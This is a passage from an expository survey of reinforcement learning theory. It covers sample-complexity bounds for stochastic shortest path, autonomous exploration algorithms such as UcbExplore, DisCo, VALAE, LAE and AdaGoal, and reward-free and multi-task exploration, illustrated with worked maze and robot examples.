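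This is because a low-cost action can be worth considering even if it very rarely succeeds. An action that costs 0.01 and reaches the goal once in 1,000 tries has an expected cost of 10. If it succeeds once in 900 tries, its expected cost is 9. Telling the two apart takes about 100 successes, and therefore about 100,000 tries. The learner has to make these tries even if the best policy uses a high-cost action that reaches the goal quickly. If the learner knows an upper bound on T⋆ in advance, it can ignore policies that take longer, and this bound replaces B/c_min in the formula whenever it is smaller.

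When an action costs nothing, no finite number of tries may be enough to tell which action is best. In an example by Chen and colleagues, the robot can leave a room at a cost of 0.5 or wait there for free. Suppose it has tried waiting n times and nothing has changed. Waiting might still have a 1/n chance of leading to the goal, which would make it the best choice. It might instead have a 1/n chance of leading to a place from which reaching the goal costs 1, which would make leaving best. The data can't reliably distinguish the two cases, and the wrong choice costs 0.5 too much. More tries don't help, because the probability could be smaller still. Regret bounds like EB-SSP's still hold when some steps are free, if the learner adds a tiny artificial cost to those steps.

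### Learning without a simulator

A robot that has to walk everywhere itself can need exponentially many steps, even if every step costs 1. Chen and colleagues prove this with a combination lock. From the entrance, every action takes the robot to the first stage of the lock with a tiny probability p, and otherwise straight to the goal. The lock works like Jamieson's, except that its last stage leads to the goal and a wrong action sends the robot back to the first stage instead of into a dead end.

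A lock with 4 actions and 20 stages has about 1.1 trillion possible sequences. For ε = 0.1, the proof sets p to one in 2.7 trillion, so the robot will probably not see the lock in its first trillion episodes. A policy chosen without having seen the lock can at best move at random there, which takes more than a trillion steps on average. A fixed guess at the sequence would almost certainly be wrong and leave the robot in the lock forever. Multiplied by p, the random policy's steps add at least 0.4 to the expected cost from the entrance, four times the permitted error.

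In general, finding an ε-optimal policy can take on the order of A^m/ε steps, where m is the smaller of B and S − 3. But the lock hardly matters for regret, because a robot that falls in while it is still learning can test the actions stage by stage and get out within 650 steps. The robot can again learn a final policy efficiently if it can go straight to the goal from any state for a fixed penalty, and Chen and colleagues expect similar results if it can be reset to the entrance.

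### Why the number of states remains

These bounds don't include the number of goals because there is only one, though a robot that treated a million goals as separate problems would need a separate run for each. The distance to the goal, B, replaces the horizon, H, so UCBVI's H²SA/ε² episodes become B²SA/ε² in the leading term of the regret bounds. The factor S remains, and the lower bounds show that it is necessary.

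For positive costs, Chen and colleagues use a tree as their worst-case problem, much like the tree used to prove the lower bound for ordinary MDPs. One action at one leaf may reach the goal slightly more often than the others, so the learner has to test every action at every leaf, even though each leaf is only a few moves from the start.

The robot in the maze starts 12 steps from the goal, and that distance matters more to it than B, which is 50 because of the farthest corner. If someone builds a new wing with another 1,000 states on the far side, the robot still starts 12 steps from the goal, but S doubles and B may rise. Even if B stays at 50, the leading term requires twice as many episodes, and the second term of EB-SSP with B known requires four times as many. Unless the robot can already rule out a short cut through the new wing, it will explore the wing when it follows an optimistic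 plan.

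## Learning to reach every nearby state: from UcbExplore to AdaGoal

A robot's owner may want it to learn its way around a new building before it has a particular room to go to, so that it can later fetch things from any room nearby. Lim and Auer (2012) made this a precise problem in *Autonomous Exploration For Navigating In MDPs*. The agent gets no rewards, or ignores them. It has to learn a policy for reaching each state within a given distance of its starting state. Its performance is measured by the number of steps it spends exploring, and fewer is better.

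The user sets a distance L, and a state lies within L steps if some policy reaches it from the start in at most L steps on average. The agent also has a reset action that returns it directly to the start from anywhere. Without this action, a robot that fell into a cellar with no exit could never explore anything else.

### Which states count as nearby

Some states within L steps are very hard to learn to reach. Suppose every door in the entrance hall leads to one of 1,000 side rooms at random, and every side room has a door to the library. The library is only two steps away. Each side room is much further away, because the robot can't choose which one it enters and needs about 1,000 attempts to land in a particular one. If the right door to the library differs between side rooms, the robot has to learn it separately in each one. Lim and Auer proved that finding every state within L steps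 can take a number of steps exponential in L or in the number of such states, because the best route to a nearby state may lead through a huge number of states that are not nearby.

They therefore left out states like the library. Tarbouriech, Valko and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Sample Complexity for Incremental Autonomous Exploration in MDPs*, call the remaining states incrementally controllable. This set begins with the starting state, and another state is added if some policy reaches it in at most L steps on average while resetting whenever it enters a state not yet in the set. For L = 10, no such policy reaches the library, because the robot has to reset in every side room. If moves never fail, no room within L steps is left out, because every room on the shortest route to it is nearer still. From here on, "nearby states" are the incrementally controllable ones, and S_L is their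 number.

### How UcbExplore avoids the rest of the building

Lim and Auer's algorithm, UcbExplore, keeps a list of known states, for which it has a reliable policy, and a list of candidates, which it has seen but cannot yet reach reliably. It alternates between two activities:

1. **State discovery.** The robot goes to a newly known state, tries every action there many times, and adds any new states it sees to the candidates.
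2. **Policy evaluation.** The algorithm picks the candidate that looks easiest to reach under an optimistic reading of the data, and the robot runs the optimistic policy for it again and again. If the policy does well enough, the candidate becomes known. If not, the algorithm selects another candidate and policy.

The robot never goes more than one step beyond the known rooms, so it spends no time on rooms far away. It is also unlikely to miss a nearby room. If a policy reaches a new room from the known ones in at most L steps on average, at least one action in one known room leads there with probability 1/L or more. Otherwise each step would have less than a 1/L chance of reaching it, and the average wait would be longer than L steps.

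Trying each action somewhat more than L times is therefore enough to see every room that could come next. *Autonomous Exploration for Navigating in MDPs Using Blackbox RL Algorithms* (Gajane, Auer and Ortner) uses L·ln(8ALk²/δ) tries in a related algorithm, where k is the number of known states. With L = 10, five actions (four directions and the reset), 100 known rooms and δ = 0.05, that is 182 tries of each action in each room. The robot needs about 12 steps for each try, so discovery takes around a million steps, however many other rooms the building has.

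Evaluation takes many more steps. UcbExplore cuts off each attempt after L + L²/ε steps and makes up to 6(L/ε)³·ln(16k²/δ) attempts with one policy, where ε is the number of extra steps the user tolerates. For ε = 1, that is about 90,000 attempts of up to 110 steps each.

The total number of steps is Õ(L⁶S_L·A/ε³), although the bound counts the states that are nearby for a distance of L + ε, a few more than S_L. The total number of states S appears only in a logarithm. Tarbouriech and colleagues found two gaps in the original analysis. It misapplied a probability argument, an error that a different definition of regret repairs, and it claimed that the method works with infinitely many states. The proof needs every estimate for every candidate to be right at once, but nobody knows in advance which states will become candidates, so with infinitely many states there is no finite list of estimates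 to cover.

### Reducing the cost of each nearby state

Tarbouriech and colleagues designed DisCo ("Discover and Control") to estimate the transition probabilities once and use them for all goals. In each round, the robot returns to the known states until it has tried every action there a prescribed number of times. The algorithm then discards candidates that no action in a known state reaches with an estimated probability of at least (1 − ε/2)/L. For each remaining candidate, it calculates the most favourable route that resets outside the known states. If the shortest of these routes takes at most L steps, the candidate at its end becomes known. Otherwise DisCo stops exploring and recalculates the policies for all known states, because a room it discovered late may offer a short cut to one it discovered early.

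The prescribed number of tries per action is about L⁴Γ/ε², where Γ is the largest number of nearby states to which a single action can lead. There are S_L·A actions to try, and each try takes about L steps, so the total is of order L⁵Γ·S_L·A/ε² steps. UcbExplore's bound has a higher power of 1/ε partly because its cut-off of L + L²/ε steps is longer than necessary. With L = 10 and ε = 0.01, the cut-off is 10,010 steps, while Tarbouriech and colleagues prove that 396 are enough.

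The simulations used a "confusing chain", in which one action leads to a random side room and every side room leads straight to the end of the chain. With L = 4.5 and tolerances of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8, DisCo found all the nearby states sooner than UcbExplore, by a margin that grew as the tolerance shrank. Both algorithms were run without the constants and logarithms in the theory, so the results support the comparison between them but not the sizes of the bounds.

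*Near-Optimal Algorithms for Autonomous Exploration and Multi-Goal Stochastic Shortest Path* (Cai, Ma and Du, 2022) reduced the power of L. Its algorithm, VALAE, starts with a rough run of DisCo, which it uses only to get a list of rooms that includes all the nearby ones and none that takes more than 2L steps to reach. It then treats everything outside the list as a single state whose only action is to reset. It also collects fresh data, because the old data helped determine the list and the proof could not treat the two as independent.

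After that, VALAE handles one goal at a time, using planning methods from the stochastic shortest path problem. The robot runs the optimistic policy for a goal many times. If the average cost is close to the planned cost, VALAE accepts the policy and moves on. If the average is too high, or if the number of times the robot has tried some action has doubled, VALAE plans again with the new data. VALAE mostly tries the actions that matter for the routes it is testing, whereas DisCo tries every action equally often. VALAE's analysis can also use the variance of the remaining distance, as the analysis of UCBVI does.

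The resulting bound contains S_2L, the number of nearby states when the distance limit is 2L instead of L. In a maze on a flat floor, this is about four times S_L. In a building where every room leads to two new ones, 2,047 rooms lie within 10 steps and about two million within 20. Chen, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2023), in *Layered State Discovery for Incremental Autonomous Exploration*, avoid the dependence on S_2L by adding states in layers. The first layer is the starting state alone. Each further layer contains every state that the robot can reach within L steps on average if it resets whenever it leaves the previous layer. The layers stop growing after at most S_L rounds, and the last one is the set of nearby states. Their algorithm, LAE, expands its list of known states only when it has a complete new layer. It is the first to work with infinitely many states, because its bound contains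 the logarithm of the number of nearby states, not of all states.

The table compares the leading terms. The example is a building with a million rooms, of which 100 are nearby for L = 10 and 400 for L = 20. There are five actions, each move has at most three possible outcomes (Γ = 3), and the tolerance ε is one step.

| Algorithm | Leading term, in steps | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| UcbExplore | L⁶·S_L·A/ε³ | 500 million |
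| DisCo | L⁵·Γ·S_L·A/ε² | 150 million |
| VALAE | L³·S_2L·A/ε² | 2 million |
| LAE | L³·Γ·S_L·A/ε² | 1.5 million |
| LAE, if it can identify the layers clearly | L³·S_L·A/ε² | 500,000 |
| Lower bound | L³·S_L·A/ε² | 500,000 |

For UcbExplore, the table uses the bound given by Tarbouriech and colleagues and by Gajane and colleagues. The comparisons in the VALAE and LAE papers include an extra factor of S_L or Γ. The original theorem probably doesn't have this factor, since Auer co-wrote both the original paper and the one by Gajane and colleagues.

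Later algorithms also gave better guarantees. UcbExplore only guarantees a policy that reaches each room within L + ε steps, so its policy for a room two steps away may take 11. DisCo and VALAE guarantee at most ε steps more than the shortest nearby route, or 3 steps for this room. LAE's tolerance is proportional to each room's distance, so its guarantee for this room is 2.2 steps.

The leading terms understate how many steps the newer algorithms need. VALAE's bound also includes the term L³·S_2L²·A, which is 800 million steps in the example. With the constants and logarithms in the paper and δ = 0.05, VALAE has to run a policy about 1.4 billion times before accepting it. LAE's bound contains the twelfth power of a logarithm, and the twelfth power of ln 100 is about 90 million. The newer algorithms improve how the number of steps grows with L and ε, but none of these numbers is a practical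 estimate for a robot in a real building.

Cai and colleagues also proved the first lower bound for the problem. In their worst case, the agent moves from the starting state to a middle state with probability 2/L per step. There, one action leads to the goal with probability 2/L per step, and every other action does so with a slightly lower probability. The best policy takes L/2 + L/2 = L steps on average. A policy that uses any other action takes too long, so the agent has to find the best one. Because the two probabilities are small and close together, telling them apart takes on the order of L³/ε² tries. With many middle states, the agent has to do this for about S_L·A actions.

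### Using any low-regret algorithm

Gajane and colleagues proved that any algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than the number of steps can learn to reach all the nearby states. Their method, META-EXPLORE, runs the algorithm on one candidate state at a time and saves its complete records at the start of every episode. To reach the same state later, the method draws one of the saved records at random and continues the algorithm from there. If it has not reached the state after (1 + 8/r)·L steps, where r = ε/L is the relative tolerance (at most 1), it resets and draws again.

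Converting regret to sample complexity by random draw fails in the stochastic shortest path problem but works here, because the reset action limits the loss from a bad draw. The method's generality makes the bound large. With UCRL2 as the algorithm, it is of order S_L⁴A³L³/r⁴, or about 10¹⁷ steps in the example. The advantage is that a better regret bound for a special kind of building automatically gives a better exploration bound for it.

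### AdaGoal: the most uncertain goal within range

UcbExplore and VALAE test a policy over many episodes before deciding whether to keep it, and DisCo requires a fixed amount of data for every action. In *Adaptive Multi-Goal Exploration*, Tarbouriech, Darwiche Domingues and colleagues (2022) proposed a simpler rule, AdaGoal, that is closer to how practitioners train goal-conditioned agents. The agent chooses a goal, pursues it for one episode, and chooses again.

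AdaGoal keeps two numbers for every goal g in the goal space. D(g) is an optimistic estimate of the distance, which with high probability is no greater than the true one. E(g) is an upper bound on how much D(g) underestimates the true distance. The user sets the radius L and the tolerance ε, and the agent repeats the following:

1. Among the goals with D(g) ≤ L, it picks the one with the largest E(g).
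2. It follows the optimistic policy for that goal for H steps, where H is a fixed number somewhat larger than L, and then resets.
3. It updates D and E for all goals with the new data.
4. It stops if E(g) ≤ ε for every goal with D(g) ≤ L.

Suppose L = 10. The cloakroom has D = 2 and E = 0.5, because the robot has been there often. A gallery has D = 7 and E = 6, and an attic has D = 14 and E = 20. AdaGoal picks the gallery, because the robot has little left to learn about the cloakroom and the attic is too far away even on an optimistic estimate. At the beginning, every room other than the start has D = 1 and E = H, so they are all within range. As the robot explores, D rises for rooms that it struggles to reach, and a room that doesn't exist or has no entrance eventually goes out of range.

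For a maze with S states, the estimates come from a version of UCBVI, which gives the algorithm its full name, AdaGoal-UCBVI. Each step costs 1 until the robot is at the goal, and the algorithm subtracts the bonus b(s, a) from the cost, as EB-SSP does. In simplified form, working backwards from step H,

Qₕ(s, a, g) = 1 − b(s, a) + Σ p̂(s′ | s, a)·Vₕ₊₁(s′, g),

where Vₕ(s, g) is the lowest Qₕ(s, a, g) over the actions, and 0 at the goal. D(g) is the value at the start. The error estimate follows the same route and adds up twice the bonuses on the way:

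Uₕ(s, a, g) = 2b(s, a) + Σ p̂(s′ | s, a)·Uₕ₊₁(s′, a′, g),

where a′ is the action the policy takes in s′. The value of U at the start, plus a fixed allowance of 8ε/9, is E(g). E(g) is therefore large when the planned route to g uses actions that the robot has seldom tried.

### Why AdaGoal stops

The proof that AdaGoal finishes takes three steps.

First, AdaGoal picks the goal with the largest error estimate E(g) and stops once that estimate is at most ε, so the chosen goal has E(g) > ε in each of the N episodes before it stops. These N estimates add up to more than εN. Because of the fixed allowance, only the part of each estimate above 8ε/9 counts, but this affects only the constant.

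Second, the errors can't all stay large. The error estimate for an episode is a sum of bonuses along the route, and the bonuses shrink as the robot repeats actions. The calculation for UCBVI carries over and gives a total of order

H√(SAN) + H²S²A.

This holds for any sequence of goals. A door leads to the same places whatever the robot's goal, so the counts from an episode spent heading to the gallery also improve the estimates for reaching the kitchen.

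Third, the two results together limit N. Leaving out the term that does not grow with N,

εN ≤ H√(SAN), so √N ≤ H√(SA)/ε and N ≤ H²SA/ε².

Each episode has H steps and a reset, where H is proportional to L up to a logarithmic factor. The total is Õ(L³SA/ε²) steps. This omits a term of L³S²A/ε, which is no larger than the main term if ε ≤ 1/S.

When AdaGoal stops, its answer is correct with probability at least 1 − δ. D never overestimates the distance, so every goal within L steps has D(g) ≤ L and is on the final list. Each goal on the list has a true distance of at most D(g) + E(g), which is at most L + ε, and comes with a policy whose average time to reach it is within ε of the best.

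That last part depends on the reset. The returned policy runs for H steps and, if it has not reached the goal, resets and tries again. If an attempt takes v steps on average, counting a failure as H steps, and fails with probability q, the average number of steps to the goal, including retries, is (v + q)/(1 − q). With v = 10 and q = 0.001, that is 10.01. A fall into an unexplored cellar therefore adds at most H steps and another attempt.

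A user who doesn't know which radius to choose can run AdaGoal with L = 2, 4, 8 and so on. The number of exploration steps grows with the cube of L, so all the earlier runs together take only about a seventh as many steps as the last one.

### Which states AdaGoal pays for

In AdaGoal's bound, S counts all states in the building, not just the nearby ones. AdaGoal also has a broader task, because it has to learn to reach every goal within L steps, including ones like the library. Reaching such goals can require passing through any part of the building. In the building with a million rooms, with L = 10 and ε = 1, the main term is 5 billion steps and the other term is 5,000 trillion. An agent that needs to reach only the nearby rooms has a much better guarantee with DisCo.

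Even in a building with 1,000 rooms, the second term is larger than the main term unless ε is below a thousandth of a step. For ε = 1, the main term is 5 million steps and the second is 5 billion. The soft-O notation also omits large factors. When L = 10 and ε = 1, the paper's formula gives H = 415 steps, so replacing H³ by L³ leaves out a factor of about 70,000.

For very small ε, the main term is the best possible. Tarbouriech and colleagues constructed a worst case in which the robot waits at the start for about L/2 steps on average before it reaches a decision state. Most actions there lead to the goal with probability 1/2 and otherwise back to the start. One action has a slightly higher probability, by about ε/L, so finding it takes on the order of L²/ε² tries of every action. Each try takes about L/2 steps of waiting, which gives L³A/ε², and replacing the decision state with a tree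 of them adds a factor of S. The tree has to fit within the radius, so the result holds for up to A^(L/3 − 2) states. With five actions and L = 30, that is 390,625.

Earlier lower bounds for tasks with H steps got their third factor of H from a bad state in which the agent stays until the episode ends. An agent with a reset action can leave such a state immediately, so here the third factor comes from the waiting time at the start.

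### What happens without a reset

Tarbouriech and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can solve the problem efficiently without a reset, using a building with only five states. From the entrance, the robot nearly always goes to a waiting room and then reaches the goal in a few steps. One time in a million, it arrives at a fork instead. One action at the fork leads to the goal, and every other action leads to a pit, from which the robot needs two million steps on average to reach the goal.

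A policy that chooses wrongly at the fork takes two million extra steps with probability one in a million. This adds two steps to its average, more than the largest allowed tolerance of one. The agent therefore has to learn the right action, which it can't do until it has seen the fork, and that takes on the order of a million steps. Making the fork rarer and the pit deeper increases this number without limit, while L, S, A and ε stay the same. If every state is reachable from every other, an algorithm can still succeed without a reset, but the number of steps it needs grows with the diameter, which is about two million here.

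A reset takes the robot out of the pit. A wrong choice at the fork then wastes a few steps once in a million attempts, and the agent never needs to learn which action is right. The combination lock that makes a single fixed goal exponentially hard to learn works the same way, so a reset removes that difficulty too.

A reset is a strong requirement for a physical robot, because someone or something has to bring it back from wherever it ends up, but resetting a simulator is trivial.

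### Linear mixtures: many goals, few unknowns

The factor SA in the lower bound comes from mazes where trying one action tells the agent nothing about the others. In a linear mixture MDP, all the transition probabilities depend on d unknown weights:

p(s′ | s, a) = θ₁φ₁(s′ | s, a) + … + θ_dφ_d(s′ | s, a).

The agent knows the functions φ₁, …, φ_d and has to learn only the weights. For example, a robot may have one model of how it moves on a dry floor and another for a wet floor, and the real building may be a mixture of the two in unknown proportions. What the robot learns about the proportions in one corridor then applies in all the others.

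Learning the weights is a regression problem like the one in linear bandits. For any planned value function V, the average of V at the next state is θ₁ψ₁ + … + θ_dψ_d, where ψᵢ is the sum of φᵢ(s′ | s, a)·V(s′) over all next states s′. The agent can calculate the ψᵢ in advance and observes V at the state it reaches, so each step gives it one noisy observation of a linear function of θ. The algorithm, AdaGoal-UCRL-VTR, uses one regression for the distances and another for their errors.

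The goal selection and the proof are the same as before. The error estimates over N episodes now add up to about √(H³d²N), so N is at most about H³d²/ε², and the number of steps is

Õ(L⁴d²/ε²).

With d = 10, L = 10 and ε = 1, the bound is a million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, regardless of the number of states or actions. It has one more factor of L than the bound for ordinary mazes, but Tarbouriech and colleagues expect that variance-based bonuses could improve it.

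The number of goals G appears only inside a logarithm. The estimates for all goals must be valid at once, so each may fail with probability at most δ/G, and the margins grow with ln(G/δ). Going from a thousand goals to a million with δ = 0.05 raises this logarithm from 9.9 to 16.8. The same increase makes the computation take a thousand times as long, because the algorithm calculates D and E separately for each goal.

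This was the first guarantee of its kind for reaching goals with linear features, but it still requires a finite set of states. The agent also has to know the functions φᵢ exactly, which is a strong assumption for a building it has never seen. It learns to reach every goal within L steps, even if its user cares about only one. Diaz-Bone and colleagues designed DISCOVER for that case.

### A grid-world and a robot arm

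Tarbouriech and colleagues tested the goal selection on a grid-world with 52 states in two rooms. The robot starts in a corner of the larger room. The smaller room has four states, and the robot can enter it only from the starting state, where each move has a one-in-a-thousand chance of taking it there. The small room's states are therefore about a thousand steps away on average, far outside the radius of L = 40. Over 1,000 episodes of 50 steps, AdaGoal-UCBVI learned to ignore the small room and mostly chose goals in the parts of the large room furthest from the start. The rule worked in this small example even though the episodes were much shorter than the theory requires. The formula for H gives about 1,830 steps for this radius, even with ε = 1.

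The other test used a simulated robot arm with two tasks, pushing an object to a target position (FetchPush) and picking it up and placing it there (FetchPickAndPlace). The possible goals are continuous, so the agent could not count visits to each state. Instead, it trained several neural networks to predict the distance to a goal, starting each from different random values, and used their disagreement as E(g). It drew a batch of random goals and chose one with probability proportional to the disagreement. VDS, a method published by Zhang, Abbeel and Pinto in 2020, selects goals in exactly this way, so the test was mainly a new use for a rule that already worked.

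Over five runs per task, choosing uncertain goals led to higher success rates than Hindsight Experience Replay, which chooses its training goals uniformly at random. The advantage was especially clear when the training goals covered a much larger area than the table on which the test goals lay. For FetchPush the area was ten times as wide and ten times as long, so only about 1% of the training goals were in the test area, compared with 4% for the other task. With uniform choice, nearly all episodes go to goals that the arm can't reach. The networks can all learn to predict that such a goal is out of reach, and the rule then rarely chooses it.

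The neural version left out the condition D(g) ≤ L, because with episodes of about L steps the estimated distance cannot exceed L. The experiment therefore supports practising on uncertain goals but doesn't test the distance limit. The theorem does not cover neural networks.

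## Reward-free exploration: preparing for tasks not yet known

AdaGoal prepares an agent for one kind of task, which is reaching some place quickly. But a robot's owner might later want it to patrol some rooms and avoid others, and may adjust the reward several times before the robot behaves as they wish. Running UCBVI from scratch after every change would waste most of what the robot has already learned about the building.

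*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) splits the problem into two phases. In the exploration phase, the agent runs episodes of H steps and records its states and actions, but sees no rewards. In the planning phase, it can no longer act. It receives a reward function, which assigns a reward between 0 and 1 to each action in each state at each step, and must compute an ε-optimal policy from its records. With probability at least 1 − δ, this must work for every reward function at once, even one chosen by an opponent who has seen the records. The sample complexity is the number of exploration episodes.

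### Covering the building without rewards

Some states are hard to reach under any policy, so the agent can't learn every state equally well. Jin and colleagues call a state significant at step h if some policy reaches it at that step with probability at least ε/(2SH²). In the maze with 1,000 states, 4 actions, H = 50 and ε = 5, this threshold is one in a million. The agent can ignore every pair of state and step below it. There are at most SH = 50,000 such pairs, and a mistake at any of them loses at most 50 in reward, so ignoring them all loses at most 50,000 × 50 / 1,000,000 = 2.5 in expected reward, or half of ε.

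The algorithm has four steps:

1. For each state s and step h, it makes up a reward of 1 for being in s at step h and 0 otherwise. It then runs EULER, a low-regret algorithm, on this reward. The best policy for the made-up reward is the one most likely to be in s at step h.
2. It changes the resulting policies so that they pick a random action in s at step h, and adds them to a pool.
3. It draws policies at random from the pool, runs each for one episode and records what happens.
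4. When the real reward arrives, it estimates the transition probabilities from the records and gives them, with the reward, to any planning method.

The records then include each action in each significant state at least 1/(2SAH) times as often as the best policy for reaching that state could. The factor SH comes from dividing the pool's episodes among SH targets, and the factor A from choosing the last action at random. The 2 allows for policies that are slightly worse than the best. The guaranteed number of visits to a state is therefore proportional to how easily the robot can reach it.

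The number of episodes is

Õ(H⁵S²A/ε² + H⁷S⁴A/ε).

In the example, the first term is 50 trillion and the second, which comes from the separate EULER runs, is about 6 × 10²³. Jin and colleagues also proved that every algorithm needs on the order of S²AH²/ε² episodes in the worst case, even if the transition probabilities are the same at every step. That is 400 million in the example, compared with 400,000 for a single known reward. Preparing for every possible reward therefore increases the number of episodes needed by a factor of S.

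### Where the extra factor of S comes from

Suppose an action leads to one of 1,000 rooms with equal probability, and the robot has tried it 1,000 times. For a single task chosen independently of the results, the robot needs to estimate only the average value of the next room. If the values lie between 0 and 1, the standard error of that estimate is at most 0.016.

By chance, however, about 37% of the rooms don't appear in the records. An opponent who has seen the records can put a reward of 1 in only those rooms. The robot then estimates that the action is worth 0, when it is worth about 0.37. To guard against this, the robot has to estimate the probability of every next room accurately. After n tries, the total error of S estimated probabilities is of order √(S/n), while the error of one average is of order 1/√n, so n has to be S times as large for the same accuracy.

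The lower bound uses a similar problem. Each action leads to one of about S final rooms, with slightly unequal probabilities. The hidden pattern of probabilities can be worked out from the agent's policies for exponentially many reward functions, so the agent must have learned on the order of S bits about each action. This gives one factor of S, for the states that an action can lead to. Jin and colleagues put a copy of this problem at each leaf of a tree, which adds a second factor of S for the states that an action can start from.

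Ridel and Cohen (2026) proved in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* that the lower bound rises to S²AH³/ε², or 20 billion episodes, if the probabilities may change from step to step. They let the agent wait at the entrance and gave each leaf different probabilities at different steps, so the agent has about H times as many probabilities to learn.

### A fixed list of hidden tasks

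An owner usually has a limited number of tasks in mind, and the simplest approach is to learn each one separately. Each task takes 20 million episodes at the best possible rate when transitions depend on the step, so 10 tasks take 200 million and a million tasks take 20 trillion.

A single goal-conditioned policy has the same problem if the learner treats every state-goal pair as a new state. *Abstraction for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Wibault, Goldie and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that learn from previously collected data. Its error bound for an ordinary goal-conditioned policy is proportional to √(SGA/N), apart from other factors, where G is the number of goals and N is the amount of data. Doubling the number of goals therefore requires twice as much data to keep the bound constant. Wibault, Goldie and colleagues address this by grouping state-goal pairs that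 call for similar behaviour.

*Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and Singla, 2020) showed that an agent can use the same data for several tasks even if it knows none of them while it explores. The paper's algorithm, UCBZero, is optimistic Q-learning with the reward left out of the update and the bonus doubled. Without rewards, every true value is zero, so the estimated values measure only uncertainty. The agent chooses the actions that it estimates will lead to the largest total bonus.

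When the tasks arrive, UCBZero fills in each task's rewards for the recorded steps. It then replays the episodes in order through ordinary optimistic Q-learning, with the bonus no longer doubled, and returns a random draw from the policies it had along the way. Zhang and colleagues proved that, for every task, the shortfall of the policy from episode k is at most the exploration value at the entrance in episode k. Those values add up to no more than the regret bound of Q-learning, so for M tasks the number of episodes is

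Õ(H⁵SA·log M/ε²).

Without the logarithm, this is 50 billion in the example, the same as for Q-learning with one known reward. Zhang and colleagues conclude that exploiting a known reward may not speed up learning, and that agents probably need to exploit only to keep regret low.

### Why a million tasks cost little more than ten

As with the number of goals in AdaGoal's bound, the logarithm comes from the union bound, according to which the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, whether or not the events are independent. If the estimates for each of M tasks fail with probability at most δ/M, they are all correct with probability at least 1 − δ. Making the failure probability this small takes few extra tries, because it shrinks exponentially with the number of tries.

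Suppose the robot wants to estimate one average for each task, of a quantity between 0 and 1, to within 0.1. Hoeffding's inequality says that n shared tries are enough if

n = ln(2M/δ)/(2 × 0.1²).

With δ = 0.05, this is 185 tries for one task, 300 for 10 tasks and 876 for a million. Collecting separate data for each of the million tasks would take at least 185 million tries.

An agent in the maze needs estimates for all 200,000 combinations of state, action and step, which multiplies the quantity inside the logarithm by 200,000. The logarithm is then 15.9 for one task, 18.2 for 10 and 29.7 for a million, so the agent needs less than twice as much data for a million tasks as for one.

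The union bound works only if the list of tasks doesn't depend on the data. The opponent who rewards the missing rooms can choose any of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ sets of rooms, so the list would have to include all of them. The logarithm of the list's length is then S ln 2, or about 693 for 1,000 rooms. This is proportional to S, which is another way to arrive at S².

Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, proved a lower bound that covers both cases. It is of order

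H³SA·min(S, log M)/ε²,

even if the agent knows all M reward functions before it explores. The theorem requires a small ε and a list of at least order (SHA²)² tasks, which is 640 billion in the example, so it leaves open whether the logarithm is necessary for a million tasks in this maze.

If the agent sees rewards only as noisy samples attached to its records, the number of episodes it needs keeps growing with the logarithm of the number of tasks, M. Zhang and colleagues proved this with a problem in which the agent already knows the transition probabilities and only has to learn the M reward functions. With more tasks, a bad action is more likely to look good in at least one of them.

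### Better rates since 2020

*Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) replaced the separate runs for each state with a reward-free version of UCRL, which reduces the value error of every policy under every reward at once. Ménard and colleagues then improved the rate by using a bonus proportional to 1/n instead of 1/√n, as *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes. Their rate matches Ridel and Cohen's lower bound.

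*Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to reach the best possible leading term for a list of hidden tasks, but only for very small ε. Ridel and Cohen reduced the additional term by learning to explore in a single run. Their agent receives a made-up reward of 1/(c + n) for an action it has tried n times in that state and at that step, where c is a constant, so the reward falls each time the agent repeats the action there.

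The table leaves out constants and logarithms, including log M.

| Algorithm | Tasks | Episodes | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | any reward | H⁵S²A/ε² + H⁷S⁴A/ε | 6 × 10²³ |
| Reward-free UCRL | any reward | H⁴S²A/ε² | 1 trillion |
| Ménard and colleagues | any reward | H³S²A/ε² | 20 billion |
| UCBZero | M hidden tasks | H⁵SA/ε² | 50 billion |
| Li and colleagues | M hidden tasks | H³SA/ε² + H⁶S⁴A⁴/ε | 8 × 10²³ |
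| Ridel and Cohen | M hidden tasks | H³SA/ε² + H⁴S²A/ε | 5 trillion |
| Chen and Zhang | M known tasks | H³SA/ε² | 20 million |

For hidden tasks in this maze, the best guarantee is still the one for arbitrary rewards. The bounds for algorithms designed for a short list of tasks either have a large second term or depend on a higher power of H.

Chen and Zhang avoid the second term by assuming that the agent knows the tasks from the start. Before each episode, their algorithm plans optimistically for every task with one shared model, then draws a task at random and follows that task's policy. From time to time it compares an optimistic and a cautious estimate of each task's value, and becomes more likely to draw tasks whose estimates are far apart. Including the log M factor, a million tasks take about 276 million episodes, compared with 20 trillion if each task is run separately.

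In tests of the method on random problems with 10 states, 5 actions and 6 steps, increasing the number of tasks from 4 to 128 raised the number of episodes needed from about 1,240 to 3,153. That is about 2.5 times as many episodes for 32 times as many tasks. The method needed fewer episodes than four algorithms for hidden tasks at 10 of the 11 numbers of tasks tested, though part of that advantage may come from knowing the rewards.

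### When a few weights determine every transition

AdaGoal can also handle linear mixture MDPs, in which d unknown weights determine all the transition probabilities. An agent that has learned the weights is therefore ready for any reward. *Optimal Horizon-Free Reward-Free Exploration for Linear Mixture MDPs* (2023) gives an algorithm that needs Õ(d²H²/ε²) episodes, or 10,000 with d = 10 in the example. An earlier algorithm needed H³d(H + d)/ε², or 3 million. The paper also proves that the factor d² is unavoidable.

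In a linear MDP, the agent knows d features of each action in each state, and the probability of each next state is a linear function of those features. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) uses the agent's uncertainty as the reward during exploration, which gives a bound of d³H⁶/ε² episodes. With d = 10, the bound is 625 billion episodes, however many states there are. According to *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022), hiding the reward adds no difficulty in linear MDPs.

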